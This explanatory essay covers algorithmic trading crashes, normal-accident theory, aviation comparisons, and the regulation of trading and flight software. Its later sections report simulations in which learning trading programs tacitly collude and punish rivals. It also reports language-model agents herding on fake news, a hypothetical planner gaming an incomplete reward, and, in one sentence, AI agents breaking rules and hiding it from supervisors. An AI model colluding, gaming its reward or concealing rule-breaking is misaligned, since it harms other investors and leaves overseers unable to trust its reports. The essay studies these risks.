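In *Abrupt Rise of New Machine Ecology Beyond Human Response Time* (2013), the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues looked for much smaller and faster events. They searched American share prices from January 2006 to February 2011 for cases where a price ticked at least ten times in the same direction and moved by more than 0.8 percent in under 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, or about 14 per trading day.

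The price jumps were especially common at durations under about one second, too short for a person to notice and respond. Johnson and colleagues saw this as a change from a market that mixed people and machines to one where only machines acted. In their model of the faster market, many programs draw on the same few strategies, so large numbers often act the same way at once and the price jumps.

The data record the jumps but not their causes. A single large order that takes every bid from $100.00 down to $99.10 can produce ten downward ticks and a fall of 0.9 percent within milliseconds, without any other program acting. In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon (2012) attributed similar events mainly to a type of order that lets a trader sweep through several exchanges at once, together with rules that protected only the best price at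 each exchange. That is a problem of market design, and one human decision could trigger such an event.

In *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements* (2018), Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues studied large price moves over ten-second periods. On average, high-frequency traders traded against these moves, which dampened them. But when several shares made extreme moves at the same time, the traders added to the pressure on prices instead. This suggests that fast programs help absorb small shocks but can't be relied on to absorb large ones.

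Fourteen jumps a day is also less alarming than it sounds. If 5,000 stocks trade, the average stock has one about every 17 months, and most are over before an ordinary investor could lose anything. Johnson and colleagues' count is good evidence that prices sometimes move faster than anyone can supervise, but it gives little reason to think that interacting programs are the usual cause.

### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

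The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a general theory of such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after studying the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them, and that two properties make a system prone to this. One is complex interaction, in which parts affect each other in sequences that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. The other is tight coupling, in which one part's output feeds directly into the next with little slack, leaving no time to intervene. Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

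Perrow also distrusted safety devices. A backup or an automatic cut-off adds another part that can interact unexpectedly with the rest, and it may make people overconfident.

*Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) applies the theory to markets. Its evidence includes official documents and 189 interviews with people in the industry. Interactions are complex because thousands of traders with different strategies trade on dozens of venues, and each program reacts to other programs' orders. Coupling is tight because arbitrage programs carry a price change from Chicago futures to New Jersey stock exchanges within milliseconds. On 6 May 2010, the New York Stock Exchange slowed or halted trading in some shares before the futures pause. This did not calm the market, and many orders went to Nasdaq and overwhelmed its systems.

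The theory also fits a crash in a different market. In October 2014 the prices of US Treasury notes rose sharply for six minutes and fell back in the next six, for no apparent reason. Treasuries are among the most heavily traded assets in the world, so such events can happen even in a large market.

A weakness of the theory is that it is hard to disprove. It predicts that an accident will happen eventually, but not when or how often, so a decade without one doesn't count against it. It also applies only to accidents that follow from a system's structure. Perrow refused to call the 2008 financial crisis a normal accident, because he blamed it on wrongdoing by financiers. By the same standard, the more one blames Sarao for the flash crash, the less the crash supports the theory.

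### When a careful firm makes things worse

Other researchers have studied organisations that do dangerous work for years with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Staff there look for small failures, report them and, in an emergency, defer to whoever knows most. Min and Borch think trading firms should adopt these habits, and they describe one firm that has.

Tyler Capital, a London firm of about 50 people, has relied since 2014 on strategies produced by machine learning, which makes it something of an exception in an industry that prefers simple programs. In February 2017 a ship's anchor cut both of the undersea cables that carried its data from America. Its programs, on a server next to the Chicago exchange's, could still trade normally, but staff could no longer watch them at full speed. They tried a slower monitoring tool, decided that it wasn't good enough,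 and used the kill switch. The response took about 30 minutes. Knight would have benefited from such caution, but Min and Borch point out that 30 minutes is a long time, given that Knight collapsed in 45.

If many trading firms withdraw from a market at once, their bids disappear too. During the flash crash, the New York Stock Exchange's direct data feeds were late by about eight thousandths of a second on average, while its data for the public feed were late by more than 20 seconds on average for some shares. Trading firms compare the two feeds to check their information. When the feeds differed, many programs stopped, as their owners had intended.

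Suppose ten market makers each bid for 500 shares within 1 percent of the current price. Someone can then sell 3,000 shares without moving the price by more than 1 percent. If seven of the ten withdraw because their data look wrong, the remaining bids cover only 1,500 shares, and the same sale drives the price far lower. Each of the seven has avoided trading on bad information, but together they have removed most of the bids near the current price.

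Stop-loss orders can have a similar effect. Suppose three firms hold the same share, priced at $100. The first will sell its whole holding if the price falls to $98, the second at $97 and the third at $96, and each sale lowers the price by $1.50. Bad news takes the price to $98. The first firm sells and the price drops to $96.50, which triggers the second. Its sale takes the price to $95, which triggers the third, and the price ends at $93.50. The share has fallen by $6.50 instead of $2, although each firm followed a sensible rule for limiting its losses.

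Min and Borch conclude that one firm's caution can destabilise the market under some conditions. The mechanism is convincing, but their evidence for it comes mainly from studies of the flash crash, not from their fieldwork, and those studies disagree. The CFTC and SEC staffs thought pauses over data were not a dominant cause, but Aldrich and colleagues (2017), whom Min and Borch cite, consider the data problem a critical part of the event. Nothing suggests that Tyler Capital's withdrawal in 2017 disturbed anyone, and the danger probably arises only when many firms react to the same signal.

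Min and Borch suggest stronger duties for market makers to stay in the market during turmoil. When they wrote, the London Stock Exchange's standard agreement required derivatives market makers to be present for only half of a normal trading day, and CME Amsterdam excused them altogether in extreme volatility. A stricter duty would have to let firms stop when they have good reason, because a firm forced to trade on faulty data could suffer a loss like Knight's.

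### Testing the theory on aviation

If Perrow is right, a system with complex interactions but more slack should fail less violently. Flight planning is a fair test because its interactions can be as surprising as those in a market. For example, few people would have guessed that a waypoint in North Dakota could stop the processing of flight plans in Britain.

Sound planning programs can also interfere with each other. Suppose a line of storms has one gap that can take 20 flights an hour, and five airlines' programs each send 12 flights an hour through it. Each program has found the best route for its own airline, but together they have sent 60 flights an hour. Flow managers can see the filed plans, give 20 flights an hour times to use the gap, and reroute the others or hold them on the ground. In a market, the equivalent rush would move prices before anyone could coordinate.

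Air traffic has slack in its take-off slots and in the spacing between aircraft. A flight with a European take-off slot can normally leave between five minutes before its assigned time and ten minutes after. En route, controllers commonly keep aircraft at the same height at least five nautical miles apart. An aircraft flying 30 knots faster than the one ahead needs ten minutes to close that gap, which is enough time for a controller to notice and act, whereas a trading firm may have a few microseconds.

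Slack also stops delays from spreading. Suppose an aircraft is 40 minutes late on its first flight of the day, and the schedule allows 15 spare minutes at each stop. Its second flight leaves 25 minutes late, its third leaves 10 minutes late and its fourth leaves on time. With no spare minutes, every flight that day would be 40 minutes late.

The record mostly fits the theory. The British failure of 2023 disabled the system's identical backup too, but flights could wait on the ground. Southwest ran out of slack in 2022, but its collapse did not spread to other airlines because they had their own crews and scheduling systems. The British system served every airline, so its failure affected them all. Traders in the same share are always exposed to this kind of common failure because they depend on the same few order books.

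The comparison is inconclusive because aviation also differs from trading in other ways, such as having independent controllers. Researchers who study highly reliable organisations would give more of the credit to how air traffic control trains and manages its people.

Slack is also expensive, and planning software exists largely to reduce waste. A spare 15 minutes at every stop keeps aircraft idle, and an unused slot could have held another flight. If airlines keep the time that SMART saves as a reserve in the schedule, the next disruption will spread less. If they use it to add flights, the system will carry more passengers on ordinary days but have less room to recover from disruptions.

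## Do trading systems find harmful strategies that nobody wrote?

People wrote the rules behind the failures described so far, even when they did not foresee the results. In reinforcement learning, people set the program's goal and the actions it may take, but the program develops its own strategy by trying actions and learning which ones are rewarded. It could therefore adopt a harmful strategy, such as colluding with rivals, that none of its developers had thought of. Most of the evidence that this can happen comes from simulations.

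### How a trading program learns

Q-learning is a simple form of reinforcement learning that economists often use because they can follow what it does. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation it might face and a column for each amount it could trade. Each cell holds an estimate of the profit from trading that amount now and trading well afterwards. After every trade, the program updates one cell:

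new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just made + γ × best estimate for the next situation)

In symbols, this is

Q(s, x) ← (1 − α) Q(s, x) + α [u + γ max Q(s′, x′)]

Here s is the situation, x is the amount traded, u is the profit and s′ is the situation that follows. The learning rate α sets how much weight a new result gets relative to past experience, and γ sets how much weight later profits get relative to present ones.

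Suppose α is 0.1, γ is 0.9 and the old estimate is $100. The trade earns $40, and the best estimate for the next situation is $90. The trade now looks worth $40 + 0.9 × $90 = $121, so the estimate moves a tenth of the way from $100 to $121, to $102.10.

The program also has to experiment, so at first it mostly trades random amounts, and over time it increasingly picks the amount with the highest estimate. Its developers choose which trades it can make, what information it receives and its learning rate, but they don't write its strategy.

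### Why two traders might hold back

Suppose a share trades at $100, and two traders learn that it is worth $112. Every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price. Each can buy 3,000 or 4,000 shares. The table gives one trader's profit.

| | Rival buys 3,000 | Rival buys 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Trader buys 3,000 | $18,000 | $15,000 |
| Trader buys 4,000 | $20,000 | $16,000 |

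Buying 4,000 pays better whatever the rival does, so in a single round both buy 4,000 and make $16,000 each. If both held back, they would make $18,000 each. But then the people selling to them would get $106 a share instead of $108, and the price would reflect only half of the good news instead of two-thirds.

If the same two traders meet repeatedly, holding back can be profitable. A trader who stops holding back gains $2,000 once. If the rival responds by buying 4,000 in each of the next two rounds, the first trader makes at most $16,000 per round, and so loses at least $4,000 over the two rounds compared with continued restraint. The traders don't need to communicate, because each can tell from the price what the other did. A price of $106 means that both held back, and $107 means that one did not. Economists call this tacit collusion, in which competitors earn more than they would by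 competing, without any agreement between them.

Programs learned harmful strategies on their own when setting shop prices, before anyone tested whether they would do so in trading. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues had Q-learning programs set prices in a simple simulated market and found that they reliably learned to collude. Later researchers found similar behaviour in auctions and among pricing agents built on language models.

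### The simulated market

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tests whether algorithmic collusion could also happen in a securities market. In each round of the simulation, a few informed traders receive private information about a new asset, whose true value everyone learns at the end of the round. They trade with noise traders, who buy and sell at random, and with investors who respond to the price but ignore news, like an institution that plans to hold a bond until it matures. A market maker also trades with them and sets the price, balancing the cost of holding the asset against the error in the price.

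The researchers first worked out what perfectly rational traders would do, then replaced the informed traders with Q-learning programs. Each program received the previous price, the previous asset's value and the current asset's value. It had no information about who its rivals were or how the market turned trades into profits.

Dou and colleagues counted the result as collusion if the traders earned more than they would under competition by trading less aggressively on their information, and if each could gain in the short run, at the others' expense, by abandoning this restraint. The programs met both conditions across a wide range of simulated markets, but they did so in two different ways.

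### Learned punishment

One route resembles the example above. While rivals are still trading at random, aggressive trading earns the most, so all the programs adopt it. Once they all trade aggressively, their profits fall to the competitive level, and so do their estimates of what aggressive trading is worth.

Through occasional experiments, the programs then learn that trading less aggressively is more profitable in one situation, when the last price moved only moderately in response to the news. A moderate move usually means that they all held back. The programs begin to hold back after such moves, which keeps the next move moderate and leads them to hold back again. After a large move, aggressive trading still has the highest estimated profit, so they all return to it for a while. This works as a punishment for trading aggressively while the others hold back, although no program has any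 concept of punishment.

It works only if traders can tell clearly from prices how their rivals traded. If noise traders in the earlier example buy or sell no more than 200 shares, they move the price by at most 20 cents, and $106 is easy to tell from $107. If they might buy or sell 5,000, then $106 could easily mean that someone broke ranks. In the simulations, programs learned to punish when there was little random trading and many investors who ignored news. Without enough of those investors, even rational traders have to trade so cautiously on their information that prices reveal too little about what their rivals did.

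### A mistake that all the programs make

When random trading was heavy, or few investors ignored the news, the programs often colluded anyway because they shared a bias in learning.

In the same example, suppose that noise traders are equally likely to buy or sell 5,000 shares and that the rival always buys 4,000. Buying 4,000 then earns $36,000 in a good round and loses $4,000 in a bad one, for an average of $16,000. Buying 3,000 earns $30,000 or nothing, for an average of $15,000, so the trader should buy 4,000.

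Suppose a program starts with both averages right, uses a learning rate of 0.1 and counts only the current round's profit. One bad round, with a loss of $4,000, lowers its estimate for buying 4,000 to 0.9 × 16,000 − 0.1 × 4,000 = $14,000. That is below the $15,000 estimate for buying 3,000, so the program switches to 3,000 and is unlikely to try 4,000 again and correct the error. A good round would have raised the estimate to $18,000, but the program would have kept buying 4,000 and later results would have corrected the error.

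The program therefore tends to correct its overestimates but not its underestimates. The same can happen with buying 3,000, but less often, because random trading affects a smaller purchase less, so over time the program becomes too cautious.

A trader who makes this mistake alone earns $15,000 on average instead of $16,000. If both traders make it, they earn $18,000 each. Dou and colleagues call this route to higher profits "artificial stupidity" and the route through learned punishment "artificial intelligence".

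The two causes call for different remedies. Making prices less revealing might disrupt learned punishment, but the bias has the most effect under those conditions. A program that kept retesting its abandoned options would presumably be less biased, but its owner would have to pay for the tests and might earn less.

Both routes make prices less informative, since traders who hold back put less of what they know into the price. The researchers' November 2023 draft also considered market liquidity, which can fall too. Ordinary investors in such a market pay more to trade, and prices are a poorer guide to what assets are worth.

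Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because the researchers themselves say there was no agreement, communication or intent. He has a point about blame, since collusion normally implies wrongdoing. But the objection affects whom one could punish more than whether there is a problem, because a pension fund selling at $106 instead of $108 loses the same amount whether or not the buyers intended it.

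### When learning programs run for the exit

The same bias can also hurt the programs' owners. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a European Central Bank bulletin published in May, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) simulated a mutual fund whose investors were AI systems. Each investor could redeem its shares for a small, certain payment or wait for a larger one that depended on how well the fund's investments did. If many redeemed, waiting became less attractive for the rest. Bank runs start the same way, because depositors who expect others to withdraw have a reason to withdraw first.

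Some of the simulated investors were Q-learning programs and others were language models. When the fund's investments carried a risk of default, all the Q-learning programs redeemed their shares, even when the investments were sound enough that the fund could have survived every investor leaving at once.

Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoids cold ones too. Suppose waiting pays $130 nine times out of ten and nothing the tenth time, for an average of $117, while redeeming always pays $100. A program with a learning rate of 0.2 starts with the correct estimate of $117 for waiting. After one default, the estimate drops to 0.8 × 117 = $93.60. Because this is below $100, the program now usually redeems, and it rarely waits again to get the payoffs that would correct its estimate.

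The working paper behind the bulletin, *Ex Machina*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, compares the two kinds of investor in more detail:

| Condition | Learning programs | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| No default risk, middling investments | All switch from staying to redeeming at the same point | Some redeem and some stay |
| Default risk, strong investments | All redeem | None redeem |
| Each investor has slightly different private information | Some keep redeeming when it would be better for all to stay | They mostly act alike, close to what theory predicts |

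The language models did not learn from repeated losses, so default risk did not deter them from staying invested. Their choices were unpredictable when the investments were middling, because it made sense to stay or redeem as the others did. Identical models with identical instructions made different predictions about what the others would do.

Being too cautious made the programs earn more in the simulated securities market, at other investors' expense, but earn less in the simulated fund. A firm would therefore have good reason to correct this bias in a fund manager's program, but less reason to correct it in a program that was colluding profitably.

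### Many firms with the same model

In his May 2024 speech *Monsters in the deep?* at the University of Exeter, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned about "deep trading agents", which use neural networks to decide on trades. According to FIN.'s *BoE looks at AI and financial stability*, he was concerned that they could produce a brittle and highly correlated market, as might happen if many firms relied on the same model, and that their incentives could diverge from the public good. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reported that he also thought they might collude in ways that evade detection.

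In October 2025 Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point, though herding was a possible risk, as Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. By November 2026 he was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). These warnings are about what could happen, so they do not conflict with his earlier view that it had not happened yet.

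A model by Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, helps to explain why sharing a model matters. In it, each AI investor's forecast contains an error that all of them share and an error of its own. If r is the weight on the shared error, both kinds of error are equally large and N investors use such systems, then the variance of their average error, relative to one investor's, is

r² + (1 − r²) / N

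If the investors' errors are independent, r is zero and ten investors cut the variance to a tenth, because one investor's excessive optimism offsets another's pessimism. Meng and Chen assume that r is 0.6, in which case ten investors cut the variance only to 0.424, about as much as 2.4 independent investors would. Adding more hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would reduce the variance less than three independent investors would.

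The value of 0.6 is an assumption, and the researchers tested the model in simulations calibrated to real data, not against observations of AI trading. But there is some direct evidence that language models make similar errors. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) cite a study of a prediction market in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. They also cite a study in which simulated traders built on language models mispriced assets together after reading the same misleading commentary, and more capable models acted more alike. If that holds generally, replacing a weak model with a better one could make each firm's trading more accurate but the market less diverse.

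Firms also increasingly depend on the same AI suppliers. The three largest outside providers supplied 44 percent of the third-party AI models that British financial firms used in 2024, up from 18 percent in 2022, according to figures from the Bank of England's Sarah Breeden cited in *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026). These figures cover every use of AI, including answering customers' questions, and two firms can give the same model different data and instructions. They therefore don't show that firms' trades have become more alike.

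Firms can suffer from shared strategies without sharing software, as hedge funds did in August 2007 after separately arriving at similar trades. If firms used the same AI model, the same problem could develop faster, and a firm might not know about it because it cannot see which models its rivals use.

### Trading agents built on language models

Wang and Saxena, both at Texas A&M University, examined 15 published designs for trading agents built on large language models. In these designs, several agents typically share the work of analysing news, proposing trades and carrying them out. None of the 15 papers described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model to respond. Seven of the designs had published code, and none of it enforced limits on losses or holdings independently of the model. An agent that misunderstood the news would therefore also decide whether to stop trading.

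The researchers gave three commercial language models shares and showed them a fake headline, and all three sold everything. They did the same when shown a fake press release that in 2000 had cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value in 16 minutes.

Next, the researchers put hundreds of agents that made the same decisions into a simulated market. With 400 agents, one fake headline crashed the market every time, because the agents all sold their entire holdings at nearly the same moment. In another test, without false news, the agents sold when prices fell and deepened a crash the size of the one in 2010 from 9.2 percent to 17.3 percent. Automatic halts and firm loss limits outside the model removed both effects.

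These results seem to conflict with those from the simulated fund, where language models disagreed with one another. The likely explanation is that the fund's investors had no reason to favor any particular guess about the others, while an alarming headline pushes every model the same way. Language models may therefore behave quite differently in a crisis than on an ordinary day, and a firm that tested them only on ordinary days could wrongly conclude that they don't herd.

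People herd too, as they did in the Emulex hoax in 2000, long before anyone traded with language models. The published designs are research prototypes, and their code contained no way to send an order to an exchange. A firm that used one would need an order system, where it could add the missing limits. But builders copy these designs, and the most popular has more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Ordinary investors are also already using AI agents. Wang and Saxena cite more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts at the American brokerage Robinhood by September 2026.

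Professional traders interviewed in St. Clair's *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (2026) see less urgency. They expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships to protect their jobs for a while. Regulators are already studying the problem. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns* reports that Breeden said in June that the Bank was working with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements to simulate which features of an agent's design cause herding. In its November assessment, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee considered agents at different institutions reacting to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

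### How far simulations resemble markets

The simulations show that simple learning programs can arrive at harmful strategies without being instructed to. They are much weaker evidence about how often this would happen in a real market, because they make learning unusually easy. In Dou and colleagues' simulated market, every asset's true value becomes known at the end of the round, so a program soon gets feedback on whether it traded well. Real shares have no set date on which their true value becomes known. The simulated market's rules also stay the same while the programs learn, whereas real firms replace their software and news changes which strategies work.

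New competitors also make collusion difficult. If a third informed trader joins the earlier example and also buys 3,000 shares, the price rises to $109 and each trader's profit falls from $18,000 to $9,000. Three traders competing in the ordinary way would also buy 3,000 shares each, so the gain from collusion has disappeared. Collusion is more plausible where few firms can compete, as in the London speed races, though the programs in those races have little time for complicated strategies.

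But reinforcement learning is already used outside laboratories. Dou and colleagues note that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses it. The programs that could collude in this way may therefore be fairly ordinary. Learned punishment and the shared bias both appeared in programs far simpler than a language model, and the bias results from poor learning, so someone who expects trouble only from very capable AI would overlook both.

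None of these studies demonstrates learned collusion in a real market. Dou and colleagues, Anand and colleagues, and Wang and Saxena all rely on simulated trading, and Hall warns about what could happen. This evidence shows that it is possible for trading systems to find harmful strategies that nobody wrote, while harm from speed and bad instructions has already been documented.

Proving that a trading system found a harmful strategy nobody wrote would require data that the public doesn't have. Wide spreads or high profits are not enough, because a firm can earn high profits by having better information. A regulator would need every order and cancellation and the firm behind each one, as the FCA had for its study of speed races. It would also need to know which programs were learning, when their owners updated them and what the programs were rewarded for.

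The regulator could then check whether informed firms trade less on their information than competition would predict, and whether they do so only after learning programs enter the market. If one firm trades aggressively and its rivals do the same for a while before returning to restraint, that would suggest the rivals have learned to punish aggressive trading. The shared bias leaves no such pattern, so the regulator would need to run a copy of the program in a simulated market and force it to retry the aggressive trades it had abandoned. If those trades were more profitable than restrained trading against the same rivals, the program had wrongly learned to avoid them.

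Such tests should not rely on a program's own account of its behaviour, because AI agents in other trading simulations have broken rules and hidden this from their supervisors. Brunnermeier's worry about opacity also applies, because a regulator can read the estimates in a Q-learning program's table but not the reasons behind a large neural network's trades.

### Surprising routes and harmful strategies

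The aviation planning tools described earlier optimise goals that people set through choices such as the cost index and the penalty for a cancelled flight. A program may find a route that surprises people, as Flyways sometimes does, but the route still serves the airline's goal of saving time and fuel.

Learning could make this less clear-cut. If an agency trained a planner by rewarding it for the minutes it saved on the flights it rerouted, the planner might learn to move those flights ahead of others in the queue, because delays to the others would not reduce its reward. No developer would have written that strategy, though it would follow from an incomplete goal that a person wrote. This example is hypothetical, and the FAA has not said publicly which models SMART uses. Comparing delays across all flights, including those the planner did not reroute, would reveal the problem even if nobody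 could explain how the planner worked.

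## Do the rules work, and who answers for failures?

Comparing delays across all flights would help only if the rules required someone to do it and act on the result. Trading rules mainly limit what a program can do while it runs, whereas aviation rules require more proof before software goes into use, at least on board an aircraft, and more investigation after it fails.

### Limits on trading programs

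American trading firms reach an exchange under the identity of a registered broker. Some brokers used to let customers send orders under that identity without any checks, a practice traders called naked access. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives an example of the danger. If a faulty program sent 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20 a share, and nobody noticed for two minutes, it would place 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

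The SEC therefore adopted Rule 15c3-5, which requires automatic checks before an order leaves the broker. Suppose a customer has used $9.9 million of a $10 million limit. An order for 10,000 shares at $20 would take the total to $10.1 million, so the broker's system must reject it, even though the order looks normal. The system should also reject an order to pay $200 for a share that trades at $20, however much of the limit remains. Under the rule (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011), the broker must control these checks itself and review them every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

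Knight Capital's router failed just over a year after brokers had to comply with the SEC's market access rule. In its first case under the rule, the SEC found that Knight's chief executive had certified that the firm had processes for complying, but not that its controls complied. Knight's loss is evidence that a good rule can fail when a firm treats compliance as a formality.

European rules cover in more detail how firms build and change their programs. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, supplements MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets. Britain kept it after leaving the EU. A firm must test a program away from the live market, and someone chosen by senior managers must approve its release. Before release, the firm must set limits on the program's orders and holdings. It must also record who made and approved each later change.

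The firm must also have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders, and it must know which program sent each one. Knight's staff lacked that knowledge when they needed it. Once a year, the firm must test its systems with twice the highest number of messages it handled in the previous six months. This test is weak if those months were quiet, because a crisis can easily more than double the traffic.

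Exchanges add limits that apply to everyone. In the United States, each share's price must stay within a band around its average over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the band is 5 percent either way. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. If the S&P 500 falls 7 percent from the previous day's close, all share trading stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 percent stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day.

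The market-wide rule in force in May 2010 halted trading only if the Dow fell 10 percent, and the flash crash did not quite reach that threshold. The S&P 500 was down between 8 and 9 percent at its lowest point that afternoon, so the present rule would have stopped trading.

### Proof before flight

Aviation regulators begin by asking what would happen if a system failed. The software standard that they and manufacturers use, called DO-178C in America and ED-12C in Europe, has five levels:

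| Worst effect of a failure | Level | Objectives to meet | What tests of the code must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, such as losing the aircraft | A | 71 | Every condition that can change a decision |
| Hazardous | B | 69 | Every decision, with both outcomes |
| Major | C | 62 | Every instruction |
| Minor | D | 26 | No set coverage |
| None | E | 0 | No set coverage |

Suppose a program lowers an aircraft's nose if the nose is too high, the flaps are up and the autopilot is off. One test with all three conditions true runs the instruction to lower the nose, which is enough for Level C. Level B also needs a test in which the program correctly does nothing. Level A needs at least four tests. One has all three conditions true, and the other three each have a different condition false, to show that each condition can change the result by itself.

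These tests can show whether the program follows its specification, but not whether the specification is right or whether the sensor reporting a high nose is accurate.

Software on the ground is regulated differently. A related standard, DO-278A, covers air traffic systems and also matches the effort spent on assurance to the severity of a failure. Under European rules adopted in 2023, the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, certifies equipment that controllers use to keep aircraft apart, while organisations can themselves attest that less critical equipment complies. An airline's route planning program generally needs no certificate like the one for a flight control system, because the dispatcher and captain remain responsible for the plan.

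Ranking software by danger makes sense, but it leaves out disruption. The British flight planning failure of 2023 caused a lot of disruption but endangered nobody, so a regulator who looked only at safety could reasonably have judged the software's shutdown harmless.

### Investigation without blame

After a serious accident, independent investigators look for the causes. Under international rules, their only purpose is to prevent further accidents, and they should not assign blame or liability. Courts and regulators can do that separately.

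Aviation also collects reports of mistakes that caused no accident. NASA has run such a system for American aviation since 1976, and removes names before it shares the reports. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the FAA normally does not impose a penalty. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A 2014 EU regulation protects staff who report honest mistakes, but not those who were grossly negligent.

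A trading firm that tells its regulator about a near miss gets much less protection, because its report could become evidence for a fine. It also has a commercial reason to keep quiet about how its programs work. The two regimes compare as follows:

| Stage | Trading | Aviation |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | The firm tests and approves its own program | The regulator or its delegates approve onboard software, while ground planning tools get lighter checks |
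| During use | Order limits, kill switches, price bands and market halts | Dispatchers, pilots, controllers and flow managers can intervene |
| After a failure | The regulator investigates and may fine the firm | Independent investigators look for causes, separately from any penalty |
| After a near miss | The firm mostly learns alone | Staff can report mistakes with some protection |

### What the rules require of learned systems

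A neural network's code is mostly a long series of multiplications and additions, and one run may execute every instruction. A developer could therefore meet the coverage requirement with a single test and learn almost nothing about how the network behaves, so aviation regulators need another kind of proof.

EASA described one in a 2024 concept paper on machine learning. Developers would define the conditions in which the system may operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, and test the trained model on data it has not seen. The paper sorts systems into three levels by how much they leave to people. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems work with a person as a team, and Level 3 systems act with little or no human involvement. The paper covers only Levels 1 and 2, and only models that stop learning before approval. EASA turned this approach into its first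 formal proposal on AI in November 2025 and invited comments until February 2026.

In 2024 the FAA published a roadmap for AI instead of a separate rule. The roadmap distinguishes systems that learned before approval from systems that keep learning in service. The FAA proposes to start with low-risk uses and to fit AI into its existing methods where it can. A manufacturer that wants to put a learned system on an aircraft still has to meet the ordinary safety requirements and agree with the FAA on how to show that it has.

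The EU AI Act leaves aviation largely to aviation law. Its requirements for high-risk systems, such as human oversight and accurate records, do not apply directly to aircraft and air traffic equipment that EASA's basic law covers. But the European Commission must take them into account when it writes new rules for AI safety components under that law. The Act leaves trading programs off its list of high-risk uses, although the list includes AI that assesses people's credit or prices their life and health insurance.

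Trading rules therefore have no special test for learned systems. RTS 6 requires a firm to ensure that its program "does not behave in an unintended manner", whatever technology it uses. This requirement is easy to apply to a program with a fixed rule but much harder to apply to a network that the firm retrains every week. If each retraining counts as a substantial update, the firm needs a new approval every time. Otherwise, the network could change a great deal without anyone approving the result.

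In February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates the EU's market regulators, published guidance that touches on AI. JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU* reports that trading counts as algorithmic if a program sets any part of an order other than where to send it, even when people intervene. So a firm can't avoid the rules by having someone click to approve an AI agent's trades. But the guidance is not binding, according to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*.

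### 24 August 2015

American exchanges introduced price bands for individual shares after the flash crash, and the bands had their hardest early test on 24 August 2015. Shares fell sharply at the opening after heavy losses in China. SEC staff counted 1,278 trading halts in 471 securities that day, most of them exchange-traded funds.

A fund's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it owns because arbitrage programs buy the fund when it is too cheap and sell the underlying shares. That morning, many of those shares had not opened or were halted. The arbitrage firms could not value the funds accurately or protect themselves by selling the shares, so they withdrew. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell by about a quarter at its lowest point, while the index fell by only about 5 percent.

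The bands then made it harder for prices to recover. Suppose a fund's holdings are worth $94 per share, but there are so few bids that it reopens at $75 after a halt. Bands at that time of day were twice as wide as usual, so the fund could trade up to 10 percent higher, at $82.50. If buyers push it to that limit, trading halts again. If it reopens there, the new limit is $90.75, still below $94, so a third halt follows. Buyers and sellers who agree that the fund is worth $94 may have to wait ten more minutes to trade at that price.

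Prices were already falling when the halts began, so the halts did not start the trouble. But exchanges had designed the rule for one share at a time, and it worked badly when hundreds of connected securities stopped and started trading separately. The exchanges later changed how trading reopens, so that if there are still too many sellers or buyers, the halt lasts longer and the range of permitted prices widens. This is the kind of learning that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, although investors whose stop-loss orders sold at the bottom had already lost money.

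### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

Traders may rush to trade before a halt. Economists call this the magnet effect, because prices seem to be drawn towards the threshold. Brunnermeier fears that AI could strengthen it. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Hui Chen and colleagues, uses a model to show why the effect might occur. Investors who have borrowed to buy shares can't reduce their holdings while the market is closed, so they sell as a halt becomes likely. Their sales make prices more volatile and the halt more likely.

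In January 2016, a new Chinese rule for halting trading seemed to make market falls worse. The rule stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. On the rule's first day, the market fell 5 percent, reopened after the halt, and fell the remaining two percentage points in about six minutes. Three days later, that second drop took only a minute or two. The authorities then suspended the rule after four trading days. Bad economic news was also pushing prices down, so the rule may have been only partly responsible.

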